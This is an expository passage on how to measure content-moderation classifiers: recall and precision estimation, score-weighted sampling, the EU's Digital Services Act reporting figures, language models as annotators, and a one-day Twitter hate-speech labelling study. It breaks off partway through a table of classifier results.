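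Recall also depended on how the service applied its labels. The service caught six of the ten posts with harms that it usually labels automatically, such as sexual images. It caught none of the other 17, which involved harms that mostly need a human decision, such as threats and intolerance. Moderators usually see such posts only if a user reports them or something else draws attention to them. Catching none of 17 posts is compatible with a true recall of up to about 16%.

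The two main annotators had a kappa of 0.80 across both samples combined, and they and a tiebreaker judged about 43% of the combined examples harmful. This kappa is weak evidence of how well they agreed on the random sample, where changing a few labels would change recall considerably.

To learn why the automated labels missed some posts, the team took 336 labelled images and found the most similar unlabelled image for each in a collection of 40 million posts. They ran these through a reconstruction of Bluesky's system, in which a commercial classifier scores images for many visual features and fixed rules convert some of the scores into labels. The rules flagged 47 of the unlabelled images. Annotators judged 36 of the other 289 to be harmful.

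In 22 of those 36 cases, a relevant score was at least 0.55 but below the rule's threshold. In the other 14, the classifier gave high scores to features that no rule used. Lowering thresholds is an easy way to reduce the first kind of miss, but it produces more false flags. Reducing the second kind requires new rules.

The team chose the 336 images for their resemblance to known harm, so the 36 misses (10.7%) are not a lower bound on the loss of recall, although the paper calls them one. The result helps explain the misses, but estimating recall requires knowing how common such misses are in the whole stream.

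### Sampling within score bands

The company can get more from 1,000 readings by using A's scores to decide where to look. In stratified sampling, it divides the conversations below the list into bands, reads a random sample from each, and scales up each result to the size of the band. Suppose the 160 missed violations lie in three bands, and reviewers get these results:

| Ranks on A's list | Conversations | Truly harmful | Read | Found harmful | Estimated harmful |
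|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201–1,000 | 800 | 80 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 9,000 | 54 | 300 | 2 | 60 |
| 10,001–100,000 | 90,000 | 26 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 99,800 | 160 | 1,000 | 12 | 140 |

In the first band, for instance, reviewers find that 10% of the sample is harmful, which implies 80 violations among 800 conversations. The estimated total is 140 missed violations, so estimated recall is 140/280, or 50%, close to the true 47%. The standard error of the number missed is about 77 with this design, compared with 126 for a simple random sample of 1,000. A simple random sample would need about 2,700 readings to be as precise.

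Most of the readings go to the band with the least harm because it is so large. Reviewers found no violations in 600 readings there, but by the rule of three the band could still contain up to 450. They also had about a 16% chance of finding one, which would have added 150 to the estimate and lowered estimated recall to 33%. Score bands make an estimate more precise if the classifier is good, but they can't rule out a large group of violations that it scores near zero without many more readings.

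In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) recommend that platforms that have to report recall use classifier scores to stratify their samples. They argue that labelling enough randomly chosen posts could be so expensive that requiring it would interfere disproportionately with a platform's right to do business.

The scaling step also affects overall precision. The Bluesky audit sampled about 111 posts for each of nine labels and reported an overall precision of 0.837. But the service had applied "porn" to more than seven million posts and "threat" to fewer than 12,000. Weighting each label's precision by the number of posts that carried it gives an overall figure of about 0.95. Equal weighting is useful for finding weak labels, but the lower figure it produces doesn't describe a typical label applied on Bluesky.

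### Sampling in proportion to score

The company can give every conversation its own chance of selection, higher for those with higher scores, instead of creating bands. This is a form of importance sampling. To correct for the uneven selection, the company counts each harmful conversation that reviewers find as one divided by its chance of selection.

Suppose the scores of the 99,800 conversations add up to 2,000, and the company wants to read about 1,000. It can set each conversation's chance of selection to half its score. Reviewers then find 18 violations:

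| Score | Chance of selection | Weight | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.04 | 2% | 50 | 1 | 50 |

A conversation with a score of 0.5 had a one in four chance of selection, so each violation found there counts as four in the log. The weighted estimate is 148 missed violations, which gives a recall of 140/(140 + 148), or 49%. Without weighting, 18 violations in 1,000 readings would imply about 1,800 in the log, more than ten times the weighted estimate.

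Labels from A's top 200 alone can't yield recall, because everything below rank 200 had no chance of selection and weighting can't correct for that.

Very low chances of selection also make the estimate unstable. A conversation with a score of 0.001 has a one in 2,000 chance of selection, so a violation found there would add 2,000 to the estimate. Reviewers are far more likely to find none, and the estimate would then leave out all such violations.

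#### YouTube's method

Liu shows that the most precise method is to sample videos in proportion to the square root of their probability of harm, rather than the probability itself. A video with a 1% probability of being harmful should then be a tenth as likely to be sampled as one that is certainly harmful, instead of a hundredth. This moves some of the sample from videos that are probably harmful to the much larger number that probably aren't.

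The formula needs real probabilities, but classifier scores often aren't, because developers tend to train classifiers on data with extra harmful examples, which changes the scores. YouTube can use labels from past samples to estimate how often videos with each score break the rules. But if those samples contained no violations among low-scoring videos, the estimated probability for such videos may be zero, and the system would stop sampling them. People also adapt to evade the classifier, so old labels can become misleading.

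As a safeguard, Liu draws part of the sample, typically 10–50%, without using the scores. If the company drew 20% of its 1,000 conversations this way, no conversation's weight could exceed about 500, however low its score.

The usual formula for a confidence interval can make the estimate look too certain, because it relies on the violations reviewers found, and score-based sampling leaves very few of these in the low-scoring range. Liu prefers a version of the Wilson interval adapted to score bands. If harmful videos take longer to verify, a team that calculates prevalence before reviewers finish will underestimate it.

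#### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest uses a similar method to choose the items that its language model labels each day. As Dobi and colleagues explain, the system gives each item this sampling weight:

weight = views × (score + ε)

The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items a chance of selection. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. The language model labels the selected items, and the system divides each result by the item's probability of selection. The scores affect only which items the model labels, so changing the threshold for removing content doesn't change how Pinterest measures prevalence.

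Over a year of daily runs, using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each area, which is enough to detect a relative change of 5–6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next.

When the team simulated badly degraded scores, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but its confidence interval became 63% wider. In another simulation, using the scores narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising them to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample heavily on high-scoring items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using them unchanged. A company can therefore use an imperfect classifier to estimate what that classifier misses, provided it doesn't rely on the scores too heavily.

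Pinterest's figure, prevalence, measures the violations that users saw. Recall would also require counting the violations that moderation stopped. Prevalence is more useful for many purposes, because if violations become more common, recall can rise while users see more harm. Prevalence at Pinterest correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting reports would be a poor substitute.

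### When to stop reading down the list

A company with more reviewers could keep reading down A's list until it had found most of the harm. Lawyers have the same problem when they must find the documents relevant to a court case among hundreds of thousands. They often use technology-assisted review, in which people label some documents, a model learns from the labels and reranks the rest, and people read the documents now ranked highest. They repeat this until they decide to stop.

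People are bad at judging when they have found enough of what they are looking for. Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, cite a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which legal teams searching with keywords believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents but had found only 20%.

Cormack and Grossman propose a stopping rule that is guaranteed to reach 70% recall at least 95% of the time. Reviewers first read documents at random until they find ten relevant ones. They then work down the ranked list, which must be made without any information about those ten, and stop once they have reached all ten. For recall to be below 70%, all ten would have to be among the first 70% of relevant documents on the list, and the probability of that is about 0.7¹⁰, or 3%.

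The guarantee requires a lot of reading when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 0.3%, the company would have to read about 3,300 random conversations to find ten violations. It would then have to read down A's list until it reached the lowest-ranked of the ten. If violations were distributed as in the table of bands, the company would have about a 60% chance of having to read past rank 10,000. Retraining the classifier on new labels during the review could improve the ranking and reduce the amount of reading.

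Reviewers can instead stop when the rate of new finds drops sharply, which Cormack and Grossman call the knee method. On 555 search topics, it was about as reliable as the rule with ten random documents and took much less reading, but this may not hold for other collections. A sharp drop shows that reviewers have exhausted the harm the classifier can recognise, though there may be other harm that it misses.

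In *TAR on Social Media*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) tested technology-assisted review on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments and 61,000 exchanges from the question-and-answer site ASKfm. They measured how many items people had to read to find 80% of the attacks or bullying. Letting the model choose the training items reduced that number by 20–55% compared with choosing them at random. The model was a simple one based on word counts, so the exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

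The experiments also left out the work of determining when to stop. Every item already had a label, so Yang and colleagues could see when recall reached 80%. They point out that a real team would have to estimate recall from a labelled random sample, which for a rare harm could take more work than the rest of the review. Checking the same sample repeatedly and stopping at the first estimate that reached the target would also overstate recall, because reviewers would tend to stop when chance had made the estimate too high.

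### What the EU requires platforms to report

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms that moderate content automatically must report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their systems. Small companies are mostly exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break these indicators down by official EU language.

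The Act doesn't define accuracy, and literal accuracy would be almost useless for rare harm. Wei and colleagues therefore argued for interpreting the term as precision and recall. They based this partly on guidelines behind the EU's AI Act, according to which plain accuracy may not be the best measure. They also related precision to freedom of expression, since low precision means a platform is removing legitimate posts.

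The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of moderation system and to justify their choice of indicators. The largest platforms first used the regulation's new template for reports covering the second half of 2025, which were due by the end of February 2026.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the results for eight platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages. The table below shows the overall figures for seven of the eight. Its last column is a consistency check. It shows the share of items that must have been harmful if all three figures describe the same set of items.

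share harmful = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall/precision)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
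| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 145% |

YouTube's automated systems were 98.9% accurate but caught about one violation in 700. Those figures fit a sample of ordinary content in which about 1% of items broke the rules. The figures for Pinterest, X and TikTok would require samples in which most items were harmful. Such samples probably consist largely of content that a classifier or a user had already flagged, so recall measured on them would leave out harm that nobody had noticed. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same sample, because they would imply that 145% of its items were harmful. They may be averages over several systems, or come from different samples.

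The platforms with the highest recall in the table may therefore not be the best at finding harm. A reader can't compare them without knowing how each one chose its sample.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could define accuracy as the share of its decisions that aren't overturned on appeal. It could then improve its figure by granting fewer appeals. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that counts of automated decisions also can't show how many were wrong unless people evaluate the decisions.

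A platform can estimate precision by having annotators read a random sample of the items its system removed. P@200 would suffice only if the system removed exactly those 200 items. If it removed 5,000, P@200 would probably be higher than the precision across all 5,000. To estimate recall, the platform needs a sample of everything users posted, either a simple random sample or one selected using classifier scores and then weighted to correct for that selection. Kappa measures neither precision nor recall, but a platform could include it in the template's field for context to show how reliable the labels behind its figures are.

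The Act doesn't require platforms to set a target for any of these figures, so YouTube's reported recall of 0.15% didn't break any commitment under the reporting rules.

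## Language models as annotators

Estimating what a classifier misses can take thousands of readings, and the company in the running example can manage only 200. A language model can label far more. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) paid about $41 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to label 4,000 social media posts under a 3,000-word policy, or about a cent per post. At that price the company could label its whole log for around $1,000, or more if its conversations are longer than the posts. Pinterest already has a language model label its daily samples. But a model can misapply a policy just as a person can, so its labels need checking too.

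### Giving a model the policy

A prompt for a model annotator contains the policy, the item and the permitted answers, which a human annotator would also get. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) turned Google's public rules into numbered lists and asked a model whether a comment broke them, yes or no. Majumdar and colleagues, who worked with posts from Bluesky, gave the model short definitions of each type of harm, the principles behind the policy, and detailed rules with exceptions. The model had to return one label and its confidence from 1 to 5. To get a severity score instead, a team defines each level and asks the model for a number.

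The exceptions matter as much for models' labels as for people's. Adding the detailed rules to the short definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and brought it closer to the human rate. Under one rule, for instance, crude language about a situation isn't "rude" unless it attacks somebody.

A longer prompt can also reduce accuracy. When Thomas and colleagues combined four policies with 40 rules into one prompt, accuracy fell by between 2 and 14 percentage points, with the largest drop for election misinformation, whose rules came last. The models were 2023 versions of Google's PaLM 2, so the size of the drop is mainly of historical interest. A team can still easily test for the problem by changing the order of its rules and checking whether the labels change.

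In some of Majumdar's tests, models flagged far too many posts after being shown past decisions. The prompt contained short definitions and ten example posts for each label. People had judged about 2.4% of a random sample of posts harmful, but several models flagged 20–55% of the sample. Gemma 3 flagged 28% when the examples were typical of their labels, and 55% when the examples were those most similar to the post being judged. Choosing examples by similarity meant that a harmless post appeared beside dozens of violating posts that resembled it. Across all the models and ways of choosing examples, 43% of the false flags were for rudeness.

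The test design may have made this worse. To fit the examples into memory, the team ran each open-weight model (one that anyone can download) three times per post, once for each group of harms, and flagged the post if any run did. Each harmless post therefore had three chances of being falsely flagged. Labeling a long conversation message by message raises the risk of a false flag in the same way. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which isn't open-weight, flagged less than 6% of harmless posts however the team chose the examples.

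Some models refuse to label certain items. With written instructions, Gemini refused up to 0.7% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated, but it refused 11.4% in a test with example posts. It most often refused posts with sexual content or nudity. Like the conversations that human annotators skip, refused items are more likely than average to be harmful, so a team should pass them to a person instead of dropping them.

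### Human with human, model with human, model with model

Once models label items, "the annotators agreed" can describe three different comparisons.

| Comparison | What a high kappa establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human with human | People apply the policy consistently to these items | Whether they share a mistake |
| Model with human | The model reproduces these people's labels on these items | Whether the people were right |
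| Model with model | The two models label these items alike | Whether either matches people or the policy |

Majumdar and colleagues report results for all three. Two of the researchers labelled all 4,000 posts, with a kappa of 0.81, and a third settled most of their disagreements. The posts came in four sets of 1,000: random posts, posts that Bluesky had moderated, unmoderated posts that resembled the moderated ones, and posts from organisations such as universities and news media.

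The published counts of disagreements imply that kappa was much lower within the sets. If each researcher flagged about as many posts as the final labels did, kappa was about 0.4 for both the random and the moderated posts, and about 0.7 for the lookalikes. It was undefined for the organisations' posts, which both researchers considered entirely harmless. Pooling the sets raised kappa because it is easy to agree that a university's posts are harmless and that most moderated posts aren't. The company would get a similarly inflated figure if it pooled the top of A's list with a random sample of its log before calculating kappa.

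The team compared models with people using precision and recall. Given the full written policy, Gemini had an F1 of 0.60 on the random posts and 0.92 on the moderated ones. People had judged 84% of the moderated posts harmful, so a program that flagged every post would score 0.91 on that set. Converting both results to kappa reverses their order, giving about 0.6 on the random posts and 0.4 on the moderated ones.

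Gemini's kappa with the reference labels on random posts was therefore probably higher than the two researchers' kappa with each other. This is possible because the agreement between two people doesn't limit how closely a model can match the reference labels. The estimate is rough, though, because the random sample contained only about 24 harmful posts. Gemini caught 16 of them, so its recall could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.82.

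The team measured agreement between models with AC1. Agreement between the open-weight models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 was 0.78 on the moderated posts and higher on the other sets. The team explains that agreement on the random posts was high largely because most of them were harmless. A company that wants to know whether two models find the same violations would learn more from positive agreement.

### Why agreement between models can mislead

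Higher agreement between two models can come with less reliable labels if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model mislabels 10% of conversations. If they err independently, they agree on 82% of conversations, and about 99% of the labels they agree on are right. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every conversation, but only 90% of the labels are right.

Language models, like human annotators, can share mistakes, in their case because developers train them on much of the same web text and sometimes train one model on another's output. Reviewing only the items on which the models disagree would miss these mistakes, as it would with human annotators, so people also have to label some of the items on which the models agree.

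Agreement between two runs of the same model is even weaker evidence. Thomas and colleagues set their models to choose the most probable next word every time, so that the same prompt would always produce the same label. This makes results easier to reproduce, but a kappa of 1 between two such runs would not show whether the labels were any good.

Low agreement also needs careful interpretation. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) collected five chatbots' responses to four safety benchmarks, each with its own classifier for judging responses, and ran every response through all four classifiers. This gave six pairs of classifiers on each benchmark, or 24 kappas in total. Of these, 22 were below 0.20, and the highest was 0.384.

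These classifiers were built for different purposes. One detects whether a chatbot refused, another whether an attack on it succeeded, and the other two whether its language is toxic. An attack that gets a chatbot to explain politely how to make a bomb has succeeded, even though the response contains no toxic language. The classifiers may also flag very different numbers of responses, which limits how high kappa can go. If one flags 2% of responses and another flags 40%, kappa can't exceed 0.06, even if the second flags everything the first does. The results are good evidence that a team can't swap one benchmark's classifier for another's, but not that any of the four is bad at its own task.

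The two highest kappas were 0.384, between the refusal detector and the attack detector, and 0.331, between the two toxicity classifiers. Gugg and colleagues suggest that these reflect shared training data or similar designs, but they didn't test this. A common purpose could explain both results, since the refusal and attack detectors detect nearly opposite outcomes and the other two classifiers both detect toxicity.

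### Each model's own policy

Models given the same task disagree less, but still often enough to matter. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models and three from Alibaba's Qwen family label chatbot responses about drugs and weapons from the BeaverTails dataset. Every pair of models, including pairs from the same family, disagreed on 10–20% of the responses. If half the responses were harmful, that would mean kappas of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

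The dataset has no detailed guidelines, so the models had to apply their own standards of what is safe. To identify those standards, the team built a simple imitation of each annotator. It compiled a list of 483 concepts, such as "ammunition", and used a program to mark which ones were present in each text. It then fitted a short set of rules or weights to predict an annotator's labels from the concepts. Comparing two imitations shows which concepts count as harmful for one annotator but not for the other.

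In a controlled test, the team told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The imitations recovered the difference from the labels alone. But on BeaverTails, they mismatched the five models' labels on 17–29% of responses, at least as many as the models disagreed about. The method can probably detect that an annotator ignores weapons, but it can't reliably explain why two models disagree about a particular response.

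The team also applied the method to human annotators, using the DICES conversations. Some annotators had marked a response unsafe because the user's message was harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. Clearer instructions could fix the misreading, but whether changing the subject is good enough is a policy decision.

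A written policy doesn't remove these differences between models. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 to quote the rules behind their decisions on the moderated posts. The models tended to quote the same rules when they chose the same label, but their quotations differed much more when they disagreed. One post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma labelled it a threat, citing the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen considered it harmless, citing the protection for provocative political opinions.

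A model's quotations may not reflect how it reached its decision. But when two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in cases where the models disagreed, their kappa was only 0.27. So at least some of the disagreement comes from the policy, and a better model wouldn't resolve that part.

### Checking the people as well

When a model and a person disagree, studies usually count the model as wrong. Thomas and colleagues tested that assumption on 50,000 comments that Google's human raters had labelled, 40,000 of them as violations. Two researchers independently relabelled a sample of 500, and a third helped settle disagreements. Between 0% and 2% of the "violating" labels looked wrong, depending on the policy, compared with 8% of the "non-violating" ones. The researchers couldn't judge another 15% of the "non-violating" comments without the surrounding discussion.

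The 8% comes from 100 comments, so the true figure could be between 4% and 15%, and the researchers caution that they aren't trained raters. Still, errors of this size would matter. In one of Google's review queues, raters find that about 90% of user reports concern harmless content. If 8% of those "harmless" verdicts were wrong, raters would miss about seven violations for every ten they found. A model that correctly flagged those seven would be scored as making seven false positives.

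With the team's best prompt, the model matched the raters' labels 90–98% of the time, depending on the policy, and disagreed on 7.4% of labels overall. The researchers reviewed 400 of the disagreements. They sided with the raters in 43–52% of cases and with the model in 34–49%, and couldn't decide the rest, so many of the model's apparent errors may have been the raters' mistakes. A team can send disputed items to further reviewers.

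Google also tested the model on 2,700 live reports, where it could have removed 41.5% of the queue while keeping 95.1% of the violations. In a separate trial, the model highlighted words that might break a rule. Raters' precision rose by 11 percentage points and their recall by 9, and they worked at about the same speed.

That trial compared two weeks of highlighting with the two weeks before, among raters who had chosen to take part, so other changes could have contributed. Thomas and colleagues also acknowledge that raters may defer to the model, so the labels they give with its help can't be used to measure how often it is right.

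### Checking a severity score

Kappa isn't always the right check for a model that gives scores. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study how people use its model Claude. Claude rated conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were. The team compared its ratings of 200 conversations with human ratings and reported a Spearman correlation of 0.84. This measure compares the order in which two raters place the items, and is 1 if the order is identical.

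The team chose a correlation over a measure of agreement because it used the scores only to compare conversations with one another. That is a sound reason, and it would also apply to a company that reads its log starting with the highest-scored conversations. But a correlation doesn't show whether the model is as strict as people are. If Claude had rated every conversation exactly one point higher than people did, the correlation would be 1, although the two would never have given the same rating and kappa would be below zero. If a company then flagged every conversation that Claude rated 4 or above, it would flag many that people had rated 3.

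Half of the 200 conversations came from those that Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged. This mix makes a high correlation easier to reach, because even a crude rater can tell ordinary conversations from flagged ones. The correlation would probably have been lower on random traffic, where most conversations are harmless.

### Correcting model labels with a human subset

A company doesn't have to choose between many cheap labels and a few reliable ones. It can have a model label every item, have people label a random subset, and use the subset to measure and remove the model's average error:

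corrected share = M + (h − m)

M is the share of all items that the model labels harmful. Within the subset, h is the share that people label harmful and m is the share that the model labels harmful.

Suppose the company wants to know the precision of A's top 1,000 conversations, of which 220 are harmful. The model labels 276 of them harmful, so M is 0.276. Reviewers read 200 of the 1,000, chosen at random, and label 47 harmful (0.235). The model had labelled 58 of the same 200 harmful (0.290). The corrected precision is 0.276 + (0.235 − 0.290) = 0.221, close to the true 0.22.

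The reviewers' labels alone would have given 0.235, because their 200 happened to contain slightly more harmful content than the rest of the list. The model's labels help correct for this, since the model also flagged a larger share of the 200 than of the full list. If the model had wrongly flagged 16 of the 200 and missed 5, the margin of error would be about ±0.04, compared with ±0.05 for the reviewers' labels alone. Without the model, the company would need about 300 human readings to match that margin.

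This method is called prediction-powered inference, and PPI++ is a refinement of it. The estimate is right on average even if the model is poor, provided the subset is random and the human labels are right. A poor model makes the estimate less certain, sometimes less certain than if the company had used only the human labels. PPI++ guards against that by giving a poor model's labels less weight. No version can correct mistakes in the human labels, so it makes sense to have two people label the subset and adjudicate their disagreements.

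The company also has to keep the subset separate from any conversations it used to improve the prompt. If it kept rewriting the prompt until the model matched people on those 200 conversations, m would be close to h on them but not on the rest, and the correction would be too small.

The simple version works poorly for rare harm. If the model wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations in the full log of 100,000, its labels will give an estimated prevalence of about 1.3% instead of the true 0.3%. A random subset of 200 would contain about two of its errors, far too few to measure its error rate. The standard error of the corrected estimate would be about 0.7 percentage points, more than twice the true prevalence.

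Reviewers can do better by reading more of the conversations that the model is likely to get wrong. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) choose items for human labelling in proportion to the model's expected error. They divide each difference between the human and model labels by that item's chance of selection, the same weighting that corrects a sample drawn by classifier score. Their method can also choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for each item. In their tests, this could give narrower confidence intervals than using one model, although the gains varied with the models' costs and errors. The method first needs a set of human-labelled items to estimate where the models go wrong. Brawand and colleagues don't count these items towards the labelling budget, but a company with only 200 readings would have to.

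### Judging a classifier with its own relatives

A language model shouldn't be the only annotator used to check a related classifier, such as one built from the same base model or trained on the annotator's labels. The model may label the classifier's mistakes as correct, which would inflate the measured precision. The same can happen when people check a classifier trained on their own labels.

Models from the same family don't always agree. The related models in Oesterling's study disagreed about as often as unrelated ones. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that Meta built from a Llama 4 model, flagged 55% of the moderated posts in Majumdar's study with Bluesky's policy in the prompt, while the general Llama 4 model flagged 92%. But models that often disagree can still make some of the same mistakes, and shared mistakes inflate the classifier's score.

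Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as the truth when they checked Anthropic's own safety classifiers. They grouped similar conversations and looked for groups that the classifiers flagged much more or less often than Claude's ratings suggested. They found that the classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But the comparison couldn't reveal harms that both Claude and the classifiers overlooked, and there would be more of these shared misses if the classifiers had learned from Claude.

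Thomas and colleagues advise against sending a user's appeal to the model that made the original decision, because that model would probably repeat any mistake.

If the company's classifier B came from the same family as its annotator model, the annotator might accept far more of B's false flags than of A's and rank the worse classifier higher, as human annotators can. Two more models from that family might only agree on the same wrong labels. A model from another developer is a better choice, but it may have been trained on much of the same data.

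The company therefore needs human labels from both lists to correct each classifier's precision separately. It could make this particular choice without the model, though, because its reviewers have time to read all 200 conversations that appear on only one list.

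## Agreement and ranking measured together on one day of Twitter

Researchers seldom label enough ordinary traffic to measure annotators' agreement, a classifier's ranking and the harm it misses under a single policy. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) measures all three for hate speech. Three native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets from 21 September 2022 under Twitter's own policy. About 0.29% of the randomly chosen tweets were hateful, almost the same as the 0.3% prevalence in the running example.

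The team mainly wanted to know whether Twitter enforced its policy, and found that nearly 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later. The team also used the labels to test public classifiers and to simulate how many moderators Twitter would have needed.

### Two samples from the same day

The tweets come from a snapshot of everything posted publicly in 24 hours. Other researchers had collected each tweet about ten minutes after it was posted. For each of eight languages, Tonneau and colleagues drew one sample of 30,000 tweets at random and another of 15,000 with probability proportional to the likes, replies, retweets and quotes each tweet had when collected. They drew the same two samples for four countries where people mostly tweet in English.

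The random samples show how common hate is among tweets, and the engagement-weighted samples show how much of users' activity involves it. About 67% of hateful tweets had received no engagement after ten minutes. These tweets could not appear in the engagement-weighted samples, so those samples can't be used to estimate how many hateful tweets a classifier misses.

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already built *HateDay*, a set of 240,000 tweets from the same day, because biased test sets had left it unclear how well classifiers worked on real traffic. It used a broader definition of hate, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones.

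One day of data can't show how hate varies with the news, and this day came shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X. Musk then loosened the moderation policy, according to *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026). The one-day study is therefore better evidence about how to measure a classifier than about how much hate is on X now.

### Who decided what was hateful

Labelling was prescriptive, and annotators put each tweet into one of three categories. "Hate" meant directly attacking a group protected by the policy, such as a religion or nationality, or inciting violence against it. "Offensive" meant insults or profanity that didn't target such a group, and the policy allowed these tweets. Everything else was "neutral". Annotators saw only the text, although an image can change what a tweet means.

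The team gave out the tweets in batches of 2,500 and hid four attention checks in each: two hateful tweets from older datasets and two invented examples of scams or adult content. If an annotator missed any of them, the team sent the whole batch back for relabelling. The checks couldn't catch annotators who labelled too many tweets as hateful. An annotator who recognised only 70% of hateful tweets as clear as the ones in the checks would pass both hate checks about half the time.

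A majority vote then set a provisional label, and the annotators discussed tweets that all three had labeled differently. Finally, the paper's first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful and corrected the label where necessary.

The paper gives the original votes for 423 tweets whose final label was "hate". All three annotators had called 103 of these hateful, two had called 151 hateful, and only one had called the other 169 (40%) hateful. A majority vote couldn't have produced the final label for those 169. The published kappa describes the annotators' separate judgements, but the final hate labels depend heavily on one further person's reading of the policy.

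The review probably made the labels more consistent, since one person applied the policy across all the languages. But to find out how reliable the final labels are, a second person would have to repeat the review independently and compare the results.

The author also didn't review tweets that none of the three annotators had called hateful. If the annotators were equally good at recognising hate and erred independently, the votes would imply that about 8% of hateful tweets were missed by all three. The true share is probably higher, because all three are more likely to miss subtle hate. Recall calculated from these labels doesn't count the missed tweets.

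### What a kappa of 0.50 describes

Fleiss' kappa for the three categories was 0.50 across all samples, so annotators achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa for individual languages ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

These figures are a poor measure of agreement on hate, because Fleiss' kappa gives rare categories little weight. If 5% of the labels were "offensive" and 0.3% were "hate", hate would carry only about 3% of the total weight. Annotators could disagree about almost every hateful tweet and still reach a kappa of 0.50 if they were fairly good at separating offensive tweets from neutral ones.

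The vote counts are more informative. Among the 423 tweets, when one annotator chose "hate", another annotator did too 59% of the time. This is a kind of positive agreement, but it excludes tweets that someone called hateful and the author then cleared. Most of those probably had only one "hate" vote, so agreement over all the "hate" labels would be lower than 59%.

The differences between languages are also hard to interpret. Each language had its own three annotators, so Spanish may have scored low because one of its annotators was unusually strict. The team tried to recruit people from different countries within a language, which may have made disagreement more likely. Kappa was 0.42 for English tweets from anywhere and 0.64 for those from the United States. Annotators may agree more about one country's slang, but the gap could also reflect the different people who labelled the two sets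 or the different mix of tweets in each.

Two annotators also classified the hateful tweets as violent or non-violent, with an average kappa of 0.67 across languages. They saw only tweets already labelled hateful, so their agreement doesn't show that people searching ordinary traffic would find the same violent tweets.

### Why the scam labels were unreliable

On part of the data, annotators also marked scams and adult content. Raw agreement exceeded 97% for both, but kappa averaged 0.25 across languages for scams and 0.71 for adult content. The prevalence paradox alone doesn't explain the low kappa for scams, as the votes on 80,000 random tweets show. The last three columns below are calculated from those votes, with all eight languages pooled.

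| Category | One vote | Two votes | Three votes | Raw agreement | Positive agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 807 | 114 | 34 | 99.2% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Adult content | 769 | 471 | 797 | 99.0% | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Raw agreement was slightly higher for scams, because nearly all tweets are obviously not scams. But of the 955 tweets that anyone labelled a scam, 85% had only one vote for that label. Adult content was also rare, at under 2% of tweets by majority vote, yet annotators mostly recognised the same examples. So scams were harder to label from the text alone, which makes sense because the evidence of fraud may be in a link or in the rest of the account.

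Because the annotators disagreed, the study's results depended on how many of them had to label a tweet a scam for it to count as one. When a majority was required, scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to have disappeared five months later, once the team adjusted for other differences. When one vote was enough, the gap fell to 10 points, presumably because many of those tweets weren't scams. When all three annotators had to agree, it was 16 points, but that estimate rests on just 34 tweets. Scam tweets were more likely to disappear under all three rules, but quoting only one figure would give a false impression of precision.

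### How well the classifiers ranked tweets

The team tested Google's Perspective and up to five of the most downloaded open hate speech classifiers for each language. Perspective's score for attacks on identity had the highest average precision in all eight languages. A random ranking would have an average precision about equal to the prevalence of hate, so the last column shows how far Perspective improved on chance.

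| Language | Fleiss' kappa, three categories | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Average precision | Times better than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.51 | 181 | 0.31 | 51 |
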